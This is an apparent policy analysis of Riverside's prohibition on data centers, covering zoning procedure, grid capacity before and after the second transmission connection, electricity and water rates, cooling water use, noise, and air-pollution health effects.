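Riverside has a safeguard that Gilroy lacked when it approved the Amazon project. The director's administrative and discretionary decisions go to the city council, and the mayor or any single member then has ten days to call for a public hearing. Falcone could therefore bring a decision in favor of a data center to his colleagues without anyone else's support.

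Fresno's code does not list data centers either, and it has a process for deciding whether to allow unlisted uses. Fresnoland, a local news site, reported that the planning director could allow a data center unilaterally and that Councilmember Nick Richardson wanted to amend the code to prevent this. City officials maintained that data centers are not similar enough to any permitted use to qualify. The Business Journal reported that another councilmember, Arias, first tried to suspend the director's authority, then settled for immediate notice to all council offices when an application comes in. Riverside's council already gets notice of the decision, though not necessarily of the application.

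A company that wanted to contest Riverside's interpretation would start with Evans. The City of Riverside's *Zoning Code Administration, Interpretation and Enforcement* makes the director responsible for resolving doubts about what the code means. An official interpretation must be in writing, cite the provisions involved and explain the reasoning. If the director finds a provision ambiguous, the city must clarify it by amendment "as soon as is practical". The city has a reason to insist that the code is clear, because admitting any ambiguity would commit it to the full amendment process.

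An applicant who lost could appeal to the planning commission within ten calendar days, in writing and with a fee, and then to the council. Each body considers the matter from the beginning and can reverse the decision. The city's procedures allow no appeal from the council, so the next step would be a lawsuit. An appeal to a council that has just endorsed the staff's interpretation seems unlikely to succeed, but an applicant has to make one to exhaust the city's remedies.

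Filing an application just to test the prohibition would also be risky. Once the city denies a request, it will not normally accept the same or a similar one for a year, unless conditions around the site have changed or the city denied it "without prejudice", which leaves the applicant free to try again. A company that was denied in early 2027 might still be unable to reapply when the council adopted a policy that would have allowed its project.

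The more direct route is to ask the city to change the code. A property owner, a tenant, the director, the planning commission or the council can apply for an amendment. If the planning commission denies an owner's application, the denial is final unless the owner appeals. When the city proposes the change, the commission makes a recommendation and the council decides. The resolution does not stop a company from applying, although the council would probably tell it to wait for the working group.

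### How easily a later council could undo it

A later council could rescind the resolution by a simple majority, which is four votes if all seven members take part. Riverside's procedures require a majority of those present and voting for almost all council decisions on permits and zoning, and the mayor can break a tie. Overruling the county's airport land use commission, the only exception they list, takes two-thirds of the full council.

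But rescinding the resolution would not make data centers legal. The city would return to its position of November 9, when the code did not list data centers and staff considered them prohibited. To allow them generally, the council would have to amend the code. Like rescinding the resolution, that takes a simple majority, but it also requires the hearings and the 30-day wait, so removing the prohibition would take at least a couple of months.

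An explicit ban in the code would be somewhat stronger because it would remove the director's discretion, and a later council could reverse it only through the same public process. Four members could still vote to repeal it. Only a ballot measure like Monterey Park's would prevent a future council from reversing the decision.

A one-vote majority can change the zoning code, as it did in January when the council passed its warehouse rules 4-3. Councilmember Jim Perry won an amendment that requires the council to review those rules after one year, according to the Raincross Gazette's *Council Approves Warehouse Restrictions After Years of Community Pressure*. The council could address Mill's complaint about deadlines by setting a similar date to review the data center prohibition, without weakening it in the meantime.

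Palm Springs has done more than Riverside to connect its temporary halt to permanent rules. Its planners expected to gather public input this fall for changes to the zoning code, and its council is due to consider a citywide AI policy next year, according to KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers* (2026). Riverside's working group has a similar subject and a maximum term, but a recommendation on AI policy will not by itself produce the zoning language the city needs.

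### Server rooms, existing facilities and public land

The code's definition of an accessory use prevents most of the problems that a literal ban on buildings full of computers could cause for ordinary employers. An accessory use is one "incidental to and customarily associated with a specific principal use" on the same lot. This covers server rooms in hospitals and city buildings and, by the same reasoning, the computers in the iVETS training lab.

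Servers that do work for other locations are harder to classify. If a company with offices in several cities put all its servers in its Riverside building, the equipment would be incidental to the business as a whole but perhaps not to what happens on that lot. Fresno officials have considered this in more detail, and The Business Journal reported that they would treat servers supporting a company's broader network differently from servers dedicated to the local facility. In Riverside, the director would decide what counts as customarily incidental.

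Coachella's ban is clearer on this point. The Riverside Record reports that the ordinance defines a data center, prohibits it in every zoning district, and exempts server rooms and information technology facilities that are incidental to a permitted business. It also has its own enforcement provisions. Riverside could add a similar exemption if it amends its code, and local employers would have good reason to ask for one.

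By default, existing data centers that operate lawfully can stay. The City of Riverside's *Zoning Code Enactment and Applicability* allows a use that was lawfully established before a zoning change to continue, but limits how the owner can expand or modify it. The owner is responsible for providing the evidence. This is consistent with Taglieri's description of the decision as a pause on "new or expanded facilities".

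The resolution left the code unchanged and confirmed that unlisted uses were prohibited all along, so showing that a data center had opened before November 10 would not be enough. The owner would need to show that it was legal when it opened, perhaps because the city had approved the building as an office or because the data center predated the current rule. A company with a valid permit should be fairly safe, but one that moved servers into a warehouse without asking the city might not be.

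The prohibition has a larger gap on public land, because cities generally cannot enforce their zoning against the state or federal government on land that those governments own and use. The University of California, for example, does not need the city's zoning approval for its own academic buildings on its Riverside campus. It is less clear whether city zoning would apply to a private company that leased public land for a commercial data center. The answer could depend on the purpose of the project and the terms of the lease.

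Perris already faces this problem with Global Stack's proposal for the state fairgrounds. KVCR News reported that one resident, Marsoules Dalviento, thought city officials still had influence and should use it at the meetings where the state would decide. If a similar project were proposed for public land in Riverside, the state would at least know the council's position from the resolution, but the council might have no power to stop the project.

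## Whether Riverside has the electricity

Mill and Falcone both worry about the city's single connection to the statewide grid, and the utility's figures support their concern. The connection has plenty of spare capacity for most of the year, but on the hottest afternoons Riverside already uses more power than the connection can deliver. How much worse a data center would make this depends mostly on its size and on whether it keeps drawing power during those hours.

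### How power reaches the city

The city owns Riverside Public Utilities, and the council governs it with a nine-member board that the council appoints. The utility serves most of Riverside. It had roughly 112,000 customers in late 2021, according to *Review of Riverside Public Utilities 2023 Integrated Resource Plan*, a staff report for the California Energy Commission by Szasz, Tanghetti and colleagues (2026). The industrial customers, who numbered only about 600, bought 43% of the electricity.

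Riverside Public Utilities gets much of its power from distant plants, including geothermal plants near the Salton Sea, solar farms, and a nuclear station in Arizona. All of it enters through the Vista Substation in Grand Terrace, which belongs to Southern California Edison, the investor-owned utility for much of the surrounding region. The City of Riverside puts the limit on power coming through Vista at 557 megawatts. The limit comes from the substation's equipment, which the utility's *2023 Integrated Resource Plan* (2024) describes as two transformers, each rated at 280 megavolt-amperes (about 280 megawatts), feeding seven lines into the city.

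Any power above 557 megawatts has to come from inside Riverside. The utility owns two gas-fired plants there, the 194-megawatt Riverside Energy Resource Center and the 36-megawatt Springs plant. Its third gas-fired plant, Clearwater, is in Corona, so its power has to come in through the bottleneck. A solar farm on a closed landfill in Riverside adds at most 7.3 megawatts, and less as the sun goes down. Without the solar farm, the city can supply at most 787 megawatts at once.

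A California Energy Commission presentation puts Riverside's peak demand at 598 megawatts in 2024, with growth of about 0.5% a year. The city therefore needs at least 41 megawatts from its gas plants at the peak, even if the connection is working perfectly. Demand has exceeded the connection's capacity since 2006, according to Riverside Public Utilities.

Szasz and colleagues found that the utility had planned enough resources to keep the system reliable, so Falcone's remark that the city already struggles on hot days slightly overstates the problem. But the utility does depend on old gas plants on those days. The system is under little strain for the rest of the year. The same presentation gives total use of 2,291 gigawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 261 megawatts, which is less than half of what the connection can carry.

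### The second connection

The Riverside Transmission Reliability Project would give the city another way to bring in power. Edison is building a 10-mile, 230-kilovolt line from an existing transmission line to Wildlife, a new substation in Riverside. The city's utility will build the Wilderness substation next to it, which will lower the voltage to the 69 kilovolts that the city's network uses. The utility is also adding about 10 miles of 69-kilovolt lines and upgrading five existing substations.

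The utility identified the need for a second connection in 1966 and formally asked Edison for one in 2004. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, approved the project in 2006. In 2007, damaged transmission lines left the whole city without power for more than four hours.

Much of the delay since then has been over the route, which crosses other cities. Jurupa Valley sued in 2013 over the environmental review and lost in 2014. It also approved houses and apartments in the path of the line, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Southern California Edison's Riverside Transmission Reliability Project*. Edison changed the route in 2016 and put part of it underground, so the commission had to do a further environmental review before approving the project in March 2020.

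Riverside then hired a consultant to look at burying more of the line, and in 2023 neighboring Norco asked the commission to reconsider. The commission refused in March 2024, and two months later the Riverside council voted 4-3 to go ahead. Robillard was among those in favor, as were Falcone and Mill, who both worry about the single connection the project is meant to fix. Conder and Cervantes were among those opposed. Construction began in June 2025.

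The Raincross Gazette's *Construction Begins on Riverside Transmission Project Nearly Two Decades After 2007 Outage* puts the project's total cost at $730 million, of which Riverside's share is about $208.8 million. The utility's 2023 plan lists $521 million, which is almost exactly the remainder, so the plan probably counted only Edison's share. Riverside customers have paid a reliability charge toward the project on their electric bills since 2008.

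The expected completion date has moved repeatedly. The list of approved projects from the grid operator, CAISO (2025), shows an original date of 2009, then October 2026, December 2028, a period with no date, and, since mid-2024, October 2029. Southern California Edison's *July 2026 Transmission Development Forum* (2026) lists the Wildlife substation as under construction and still expected in October 2029.

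Other documents allow for a little more delay. Southern California Edison's spring fact sheet, *Riverside Transmission Reliability Project* (2026), estimates that the connection will be operating in late 2029 or early 2030. In June, state regulators approved a construction request, attached to a letter by Sanchez (2026), that covers work through December 31, 2029. Edison's project web page still forecasts that construction will end in late 2028, but the newer documents are a better guide.

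### Whether capacity will double by 2029

Robillard may have meant the amount of power the city can import when he told The Raincross Gazette that capacity would double by 2029. If the new connection can carry as much as Vista, that amount would rise from 557 to 1,114 megawatts, and he would be right about the doubling.

That is a reasonable guess, but the city's project page and the utility plan's chapter on the project say only that the new connection would add capacity, not how many megawatts. On the same assumption, total supply would grow by about 71%, from 787 to 1,344 megawatts. It would not double, because the city's gas plants would stay the same size.

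The utility also expects to retire the gas plants, Springs after 2030 and the Riverside Energy Resource Center after 2039, in line with the city's goal of carbon-free electricity by 2040. Some of the new import capacity will have to replace them.

The date matters more for data centers. Robillard could be right about the year, but if the connection opens in October 2029, the city will still have to get through that summer's peak on a single connection. The first summer the new one can help with is 2030. A bigger connection lets the city bring in more power, but the utility still has to buy it.

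### How large a data center the city could serve

If peak demand keeps growing at 0.5% a year, it will reach about 613 megawatts in 2029. With the connection and both gas plants running at full output, the city would then have roughly 174 megawatts to spare.

A utility has to plan for some equipment to fail, however. Riverside plans for 17% more capacity than its forecast peak, a cushion called a planning reserve margin. The utility can meet this requirement with plants outside the city, so the margin is a useful benchmark for the local bottleneck but not a formal test of it. In 2029 the cushion would be about 104 megawatts, slightly more than the city would lose if two of the four units at the Riverside Energy Resource Center failed. Setting that aside leaves 70 megawatts. A new data center would need its own 17% cushion, so a 50-megawatt one would use 58.5 of those 70 megawatts.

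For 2030, the example assumes that the new connection can carry 557 megawatts, the same as Vista. The project will split the city's network into an eastern half served by Vista and a western half served by Wildlife. The table's middle column assumes that the city's demand is divided equally between them. It shows what would be left in the half with the data center, using imports alone and keeping the 17% cushion. The last column shows an emergency in which one connection fails and the other has to serve the whole city, with the gas plants at full output and no cushion.

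| Size of data center | Megawatts left, summer 2029 | Megawatts left, summer 2030, both connections working | Megawatts left, summer 2030, one connection down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 69 | 196 | 170 |
| 5 MW | 64 | 191 | 166 |
| 50 MW | 11 | 138 | 121 |
| 100 MW | Short by 47 | 80 | 71 |

Until the new connection opens, the limit is about 60 megawatts, and that estimate is generous. Springs is due to reach the end of its serviceable life in 2027, but the utility hopes to keep it running until 2030. If it closed before the summer of 2029, the limit would fall to about 29 megawatts. A summer peak 5% above the forecast would lower it to nearly the same level.

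A half-megawatt data center makes no noticeable difference to the city's supply. A 5-megawatt one makes little difference to the total but could overload the wires nearby. The utility has 122 distribution circuits, which carry an average of about 5 megawatts each at the peak. A data center of that size could need as much power as a neighborhood circuit carries, and the utility might have to build a new circuit for it.

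A 50-megawatt data center would use almost all of the cushioned margin in 2029. It would also need about as much power as each of the utility's ten distribution substations delivers, on average, at peak demand, so it would probably need its own substation. The similarly sized Monterey Park project included one.

A 100-megawatt data center would be too large for the city before the new connection opens. If it ran at full power all year, it would use about 876,000 megawatt-hours, more than all the utility's residential customers bought in 2021.

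These results support Conder's point about size. The single connection is a good reason to stop a very large data center from opening before 2030, but a poor reason to prohibit one that fits in a truck. A very large one was unlikely to open before then anyway, because the AI working group has until October 2027 to report, the council would then have to amend the zoning code, and a developer would still have to build the data center and probably a substation. The city could also approve a large project on the condition that it draws little power until the new connection is working.

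But ten 5-megawatt data centers would need as much power as one 50-megawatt facility, and Robillard said that several companies were interested in small data centers. The utility has no policy specific to data centers. If it approves them one at a time without an overall limit, the first few applicants could use up the margin, leaving less power for a factory or a hospital that applied later.

The last column shows a longer-term problem. The city wanted a second connection partly so that it could keep supplying power if it lost one. The more demand it adds, the smaller the share one connection can meet. In 2030 the gas plants would cover the difference, even with a 100-megawatt data center. By 2045 the utility expects a peak of about 699 megawatts, and both gas plants should be gone. With one connection down, the city would then be 142 megawatts short even without a data center, unless it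 had built batteries or other local supply.

The utility based its forecast on factors such as employment, temperature, rooftop solar and electric vehicles, using data through 2021. Szasz and colleagues do not list data centers among the inputs, so a large one would add demand beyond the growth the utility already expects.

### Generators, batteries and cutting use at the peak

Conder said that data centers can generate their own power. A gas generator on the site could keep a data center from adding to the summer peak, though it would add to local air pollution. The generator would also break down occasionally. Unless the company agreed to shut the data center down when that happened, the city's utility would have to keep capacity ready for it, much as if the generator did not exist.

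Powering a large data center with solar panels would take a great deal of land and storage. Riverside's 25-megawatt share of a solar farm in Lancaster typically delivers about 65,000 megawatt-hours a year. A 50-megawatt data center running all the time would use 438,000 megawatt-hours, almost seven times as much.

Batteries are more promising because Riverside is short of capacity for only part of the day. A battery could charge at night, when the connection has spare capacity, and run the data center in the late afternoon and evening. The battery would have to store at least 200 megawatt-hours to keep a 50-megawatt data center off the grid for four hours. If the hot spell lasted longer than four hours, the data center would have to draw on the grid again or cut its use.

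The battery would have to be in Riverside to relieve the bottleneck. The utility's plans include an 80-megawatt battery in Visalia, in the San Joaquin Valley, which helps meet the grid operator's requirements, but its power would have to come through Vista like any other import. The utility has also studied replacing Springs with two 18-megawatt batteries, which would help if they were in the city.

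The cheapest option may be for the data center to use less power when demand peaks. The utility already runs a voluntary program in which large commercial customers reduce their use or move it to other hours. A voluntary promise from a data center would probably not be enough, so the city could require a contract that lets the utility cut the data center's supply when demand nears the limit, with penalties if the company refuses.

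Some data centers could accept those terms more easily than others. A company training an AI model can often pause for a few hours, but one that hosts hospital records or emergency services would have to switch to backup generators or move the work elsewhere. This is awkward for small "edge" data centers like the one proposed near Perris, which is promoted partly as a way to support emergency services.

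### What other customers would pay

Serving a data center involves three kinds of cost. The first is any line or substation the utility has to build for the data center alone, which it can ask the company to pay for before construction starts. The second is shared equipment, including the new grid connection. Utilities usually recover this cost through a demand charge, which is based on the most power a customer draws at any one time. The third is the electricity itself.

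The greatest risk to other customers is that the utility builds equipment for a data center that never opens, closes early, or uses much less power than it promised. If the city spent a hypothetical $30 million on a substation and lines for a company that then went bankrupt, the cost spread across 112,000 customers would be about $270 each. The city could protect them by requiring a deposit, a long contract, and a minimum monthly payment whether or not the company uses the power.

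The utility would also need to secure enough capacity to cover the data center's peak demand plus the 17% cushion. The utility's 2023 plan used a local capacity price of $8 per kilowatt per month to value Springs. At that price, a 50-megawatt data center would add about $5.6 million a year to the utility's costs. If the data center's rate did not cover that amount, other customers would have to make up the difference.

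A data center that paid its full cost could lower other customers' bills. Much of a utility's spending, such as on poles, substations and debt, does not change with the amount of electricity it sells. A 50-megawatt data center running constantly would increase total demand by about 19%. If it paid as much toward those fixed costs per unit of electricity as everyone else, existing customers' share would fall by about 16%. The saving would be smaller if industrial rates contributed less to fixed costs or the utility had to build more equipment.

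Data centers can raise electric bills, as Tiernan Riggs warned in Perris, but this is not inevitable. In Riverside the result would depend largely on the contract and rate that the council approved. A careful contract would not by itself settle whether the arrangement was fair to existing customers. They have paid toward the second connection for 18 years, and a data center could arrive just as the new capacity becomes available. The council could charge the data center for a share of what those customers have already spent.

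### State rules for a city-owned utility

The council sets Riverside's electric rates, while the California Public Utilities Commission sets Edison's. Senate Bill 57 of 2025, the state's main recent law on data centers and electric bills, allows the commission to study whether data centers shift costs onto other customers, but only for the investor-owned utilities it regulates. The study could give Riverside useful evidence, but it will not protect the city's customers.

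However, Proposition 26, which California voters approved in 2010, limits what the council can charge. A city charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of a service can count as a tax and require a public vote. Riverside could make a data center pay for the costs it causes, including a reserve in case it leaves, but the city would have more trouble defending a very high rate meant only to keep data centers away.

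Another 2025 law, Assembly Bill 1207, extended the state's carbon market, in which power companies need an allowance for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit. The state gives utilities some allowances for free to limit the effect on bills. In a letter to the California Air Resources Board, which runs the market, Riverside Public Utilities objected to a proposal that it estimated would reduce its allowances by 529,000, worth about $31.7 million, from 2027 to 2030. The utility warned that the loss would raise costs for local customers or lead to cuts in programs. A data center that made the city's gas plants run more often would increase the number of allowances the utility needed, though the proposal itself is not about data centers.

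State law also requires utilities to get 60% of the electricity they sell from renewable sources by 2030. A 50-megawatt data center running constantly would add about 263,000 megawatt-hours a year to the renewable power Riverside needs, or about 70% of what the city expects from its share of SunZia, a large wind project in New Mexico. The utility expected to pass the 60% target in 2027, so it may have some renewable power to spare, but a data center of that size would probably require another contract.

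Separately, the utility must update its long-term power plan at least every five years. The council adopted the current plan in June 2024, so the next is due by mid-2029. The utility could add data centers to its forecast then, or sooner if the working group recommends allowing them.

The council will probably have to look at rates before that. Its current five-year rate plan runs through mid-2028 and raises rates by an average of 5% a year. In January 2026 the city advertised for a consultant to study the cost of electric service and design rates, according to SamSearch's *Electric Cost of Service Analysis and Rate Design* (2026), a listing on a site that tracks government contracts. If the council wants a separate rate for data centers, it could ask for one as part of that work and have it ready before deciding whether to allow any.

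## Water, noise, air and industrial land

Riverside's water supply is less constrained than its electricity supply. The city used about 74,900 acre-feet of water in 2025, or roughly 67 million gallons a day, and expects to need nearly 97,600 acre-feet a year by 2050. Its utility projects that supply will exceed demand throughout that period, according to Raincross Gazette's *City Adopts Water Management Plans; No New Restrictions for Residents*. A small data center would barely affect the water supply, but a very large one could strain it on hot days, depending on how the building is cooled.

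### How data centers use water

Servers turn almost all of the electricity they use into heat, which a data center removes in two stages, as Han, Li and colleagues explain in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026). First, air or liquid carries the heat away from the servers. The liquid circulates in a closed loop, so this stage uses almost no water. The building then releases the heat outdoors, either by evaporating water in a cooling tower or by blowing air over pipes in a dry cooler, which works like a car's radiator.

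Evaporative cooling uses water but saves electricity. Large technology companies have reported that water-cooled data centers can use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. Over a full year, the gap can be much smaller. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled data center used 6 to 10% more energy for the same amount of computing than another that relied heavily on evaporation.

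Some operators use dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporation on the hottest days. This keeps annual water use low, but the utility still needs enough treatment plants, pumps and pipes to meet demand on those days. Han and colleagues found that a data center often uses six times as much water on its busiest day as on an average one, and sometimes more than ten times.

The effect on a local utility therefore varies widely. In *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) compared peak-day evaporation at ten American sites with the amount of water the local utility could deliver in a day. Evaporation ranged from 0.2% to 134% of that amount. Shaolei Ren, a computer engineering scholar at the University of California, Riverside, worked on both studies.

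### How much water Riverside could supply

Planners briefing the Perris council in June estimated that a large data center uses 200,000 to several million gallons of water a day, and a warehouse 5,000 to 50,000. KVCR News reported their figure for an average household as about 300 gallons, while The Riverside Record reported 150 to 200 from the same meeting.

Han and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water on its peak day, and could need more than 5 million in a hot climate. Riverside's summers are hot, so the table uses 5 million gallons and scales it down for smaller data centers. The 100 megawatts in the estimate includes only the power that the computers draw, so a data center with a total demand of 100 megawatts would need somewhat less water. The last column assumes that a household uses 300 gallons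 a day.

| Size of data center | Gallons on its peak day | Share of Riverside's average daily use | Equivalent in households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 25,000 | 0.04% | 83 |
| 5 MW | 250,000 | 0.4% | 830 |
| 50 MW | 2.5 million | 3.7% | 8,300 |
| 100 MW | 5 million | 7.5% | 17,000 |

Even on its peak day, the half-megawatt data center would use no more water than an ordinary warehouse. The 50-megawatt one would use about 470 acre-feet a year if its peak daily use were six times its average. Riverside is planning for annual water demand to grow by 22,700 acre-feet by 2050, so it could probably supply the yearly total.

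Peak water demand is harder to meet. In the federal government's most recent national survey, from 2006, water systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people averaged 3.86 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. Riverside has more than 300,000 residents. If its system is typical of that group, then on a hot day a 50-megawatt data center could use about two-thirds of the spare capacity, and a 100-megawatt one would need more than is available.

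*An Assessment of California Data Centers' Environmental and Public Health Impacts*, a November 2025 report by UC Riverside researchers for the nonpartisan think tank Next 10, estimates the water use of the state's data centers. At the statewide average for 2023, a 50-megawatt data center running constantly would use about 83,000 gallons a day on site. Generating its electricity would take more than ten times as much water, but much of Riverside's power comes from distant plants, so most of that water would not come from the city's supply.

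Cooling data centers with recycled water would reduce their demand for drinking water. The water district that serves Perris told planners it would require a recycled-water system for data center cooling, The Riverside Record reported. Riverside plans to expand its own recycled water supply, but a data center would have to compete with other users for it.

The city has also hired engineers to study how to divide water costs among customers after the current rates expire in 2028. The new rates could include a charge for peak-day capacity, which would make a data center pay for the pipes and pumps it needs only in heat waves. Like electricity rates, the charge would have to reflect the city's costs. A judge ruled in May that the city had billed water customers unconstitutionally for years.

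### Whether closed-loop cooling solves the problem

Conder is right that a developer can build a data center that evaporates almost no water. But when a company advertises closed-loop cooling, it may mean only the loop that cools the servers. Han and colleagues describe a data center under construction whose owner promotes a closed-loop system that "recirculates the same water". The company has still reserved 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in extreme heat.

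A data center with a sealed loop and dry coolers avoids that demand for water. However, Taglieri reports that Conder offered closed-loop cooling and on-site power as remedies for noise and the drain on electricity, and dry cooling tends to make both worse. Dry coolers need large fans to move enough air, and they are least efficient on hot afternoons, when Riverside has the least electricity to spare.

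If evaporative cooling saves 25 to 35% of the electricity a data center would use with dry cooling, one that draws 50 megawatts with evaporative cooling would draw 67 to 77 megawatts with dry cooling. Riverside could serve only about 60 megawatts of new demand in the summer of 2029, so switching to dry cooling could push such a project beyond what the city could supply.

The penalty may be smaller for the newest AI data centers. Liquid-cooled servers can run warmer than air-cooled ones, so a dry cooler can handle more of the heat without chillers, which use a lot of power. But air still carries away at least about a fifth of the heat in these designs.

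Until the second grid connection opens, Riverside might prefer a large data center to evaporate recycled water on the hottest afternoons, because dry cooling uses more electricity. Han and colleagues recommend planning water and power together for this reason, and call the approach a "water battery". The choice hardly matters for a truck-sized data center, where dry cooling would add perhaps a quarter of a megawatt and evaporation would use little water.

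### Pittsburg's design and its permit

Pittsburg, in the San Francisco Bay Area, shows why a city council should look at a data center's permit as well as its design. In 2024 the city approved Perseus, a 337,000-square-foot data center on a former golf course. The developer, AVAIO Digital, lists it at 92 megawatts. The company told CBS News (*Pittsburg residents want city to pause data center project*) that its closed-loop design would use no water for cooling and that the whole facility would use less than 4,000 gallons a day, about as much as one restaurant.

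Pittsburg's approval allows a data center to use up to 50,000 gallons of water a day, more than 12 times the company's estimate. City Manager Darin Gale gave that limit in CBS News' *Pittsburg data center draws backlash over community input and environmental concerns* and said the project would use recycled water.

The 50,000-gallon limit is strict for a building with this much computing. By Han and colleagues' general estimate, cooling 92 megawatts by evaporation would take roughly 460,000 to 2.3 million gallons on a peak day. That would break the company's permit, so the limit largely commits it to some form of dry cooling.

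A limit on water use is more dependable than a design because the design can change. In December 2024, AVAIO Digital said recycled water would cover all of the project's "cooling and non-potable water needs", which suggests that it expected to use some water for cooling. When CBS News reported on the opposition in 2026, the company had not applied for a building permit. If the next design needs 40,000 gallons a day, the company will break a public assurance but not the terms of its approval.

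Riverside could set a water limit closer to what a developer says it needs and require the operator to report its peak-day use. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has drafted model rules that would make heavy users offset their consumption with measures such as recycled water. The rules would apply to a facility that averages more than 100,000 gallons a day on at least five days a year, so they would cover a data center that evaporates water only in heat waves. Public reporting would also help other cities, since a 2026 study by Santa Clara University researchers found very little public information about how much water data centers use. The study is described in Next 10's *Report: Data Centers Expanding into Water-Stressed, Vulnerable Communities Across California*.

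### Noise

A data center's cooling fans run day and night because its servers do. Rafael Garcia, the Perris planner, told his council that people often notice the mechanical hum at night, when other sounds die down. Backup generators are louder but run mostly during tests and power failures. Permanent turbines would add more continuous noise, so generating power on site would not make a data center quieter, as Conder suggested.

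Distance greatly affects how loud a data center sounds to its neighbors. The developer in Monterey Park chose a site 65 feet from homes, according to Caltech. The nearest home to the Pittsburg site is 420 feet away. In open air, sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the same machine would be about 16 decibels quieter at 420 feet than at 65. Most people would hear it as roughly a third as loud.

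Noise also depends on a data center's size, but distance can offset a large difference in size. A hundred identical fans are about 20 decibels louder than one. If a 50-megawatt data center had a hundred times as many fans as a truck-sized, half-megawatt one, it would sound about as loud from 650 feet away as the small one would from 65. A decibel limit at the nearest home would limit the noise from both, while a ban on large buildings would not cover the small one.

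These are rules of thumb, and a real project would need an acoustic study. Walls and buildings block some sound, and a low hum can pass through them more easily than a high-pitched whine. Riverside already requires new industrial developments next to homes to have a solid masonry wall at least 10 feet high and 20 feet of landscaping. That would reduce noise from equipment on the ground but do much less about noise from rooftop fans on a three-story building. AVAIO Digital has promised low-noise fans and extra sound barriers in Pittsburg.

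### What generators and turbines emit

Most data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. Operators usually test them every month, and each one runs 50 to 150 hours a year, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025). The assessment estimates that ten 2.5-megawatt generators, each running 100 hours, emit about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

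Gas turbines that power a data center full time emit much less per unit of electricity than diesel generators but run for up to 8,760 hours a year. Their pollution depends heavily on whether they have selective catalytic reduction, a system that uses ammonia and a catalyst to convert nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The table uses the Texas emission rate for diesel generators and rates from a study of turbines in Mississippi for gas power. It assumes the backup generators can supply the whole data center and run for 50 hours at full power.

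| Power source | Hours a year | Nitrogen oxides from a 0.5 MW data center | Nitrogen oxides from a 50 MW data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel backup, tests only | 50 | 0.1 metric tons | 12 metric tons |
| Gas turbines with catalytic controls | 8,760 | 0.2 metric tons | 18 metric tons |
| Gas turbines without catalytic controls | 8,760 | 2 metric tons | 201 metric tons |

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates this equipment in Riverside. Its Rule 1470 generally limits testing and maintenance of a new diesel backup generator to 50 hours a year, though the operator can run it longer in an emergency. A permanent gas turbine would need a district permit and the best available pollution controls, which for a large turbine normally include catalytic reduction. A turbine permitted under these rules would therefore probably emit less than the uncontrolled turbines in the table.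 The district also scheduled a hearing for August 2026 on changes to its rule on toxic emissions from new sources, according to South Coast AQMD's *Rule Update* (2026).

Backup generators could still cause a short burst of heavy pollution. At the Texas rate, 50 megawatts of diesel generators would emit about 240 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, slightly more than the whole fleet of turbines in Mississippi emits on average. Newer diesel generators with catalytic controls would emit much less. Riverside is especially exposed while it depends on one grid connection, because a failure there could start every data center's generators at once.

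The state filing on CEQAnet for a large data center project in Pittsburg lists up to 92 megawatts of emergency backup generation. Iztaccuauhtli Gonzalez, who lives across the street from the site, told KTVU that it would have 39 generators (*Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium*).

Enforcement is another concern. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), an environmental group, has asked the Bay Area's air regulator to tighten its rules. The group complains that data center operators there decide what counts as an emergency and report their own generator use. Riverside has a different regulator, but the council could require operators to publish a log of every hour their generators run. It could also ask for batteries in place of some generators. Adam Wierman of Caltech told local officials at a June workshop that large-scale energy storage could eliminate some of the direct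 health effects.

### Measured and modeled health effects

The clearest measurements come from Southaven, Mississippi, where gas turbines power Colossus 2, a very large AI data center owned by SpaceXAI. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from two satellites to compare levels of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, within 5 kilometers of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometers away. It then compares that difference in 2026 with the difference on the same days and hours in the previous two years.

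From April to July, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about 49% of its earlier average. It was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations since 2020. The pollution also spread downwind and grew as the company added turbines, which makes another source unlikely. About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase.

Qiang and colleagues modeled how much of the nitrogen oxides would turn into fine particles and how many people would breathe them, and estimated 4.4 premature deaths a year. With a newer estimate of how strongly particles affect health, the figure rose to 8.5. Neither figure includes deaths from ozone or from the particles that turbines emit directly, so the full toll could be higher.

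Turbines without catalytic controls produced 78% of the fleet's electricity but 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Mississippi had authorized the fleet as temporary, mobile equipment, which exempted it from the permits and emission limits of an ordinary power plant. More than 80% of the estimated deaths would occur in other states.

Southaven is a poor comparison for any data center Riverside could host soon, because the turbines there had a capacity of about 1,500 megawatts in May. Scaling the Southaven estimate down by emissions suggests, very roughly, that 50 megawatts of turbines would cause about one death every two years without catalytic controls and about one every 25 years with them. The estimate for a half-megawatt data center would be a hundred times smaller. The risk could be greater in Southern California, where many more people could breathe the pollution.

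These results make Conder's suggestion of on-site power more plausible if the city requires good controls, but much less plausible if a developer uses temporary turbines while waiting for a grid connection. The council could ban temporary turbines as a condition of approval, in addition to whatever the air district requires.

A data center that uses only grid power also affects health through pollution from power plants. The UC Riverside researchers estimated in the Next 10 report that the health costs of California's data centers rose from $44.7 million in 2019 to $155.4 million in 2023. They modeled emissions from fossil-fuel plants and backup generators, then put a dollar value on the resulting illness and death. Power plants accounted for most of the cost.

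At the 2023 average, a 50-megawatt data center running constantly would cause about $6.3 million in health costs a year, and a half-megawatt one about $63,000. Much of that harm would fall on people near power plants elsewhere. But Riverside runs its own gas plants on the hottest days, so a data center that added to summer peak demand would also add to pollution in the city.

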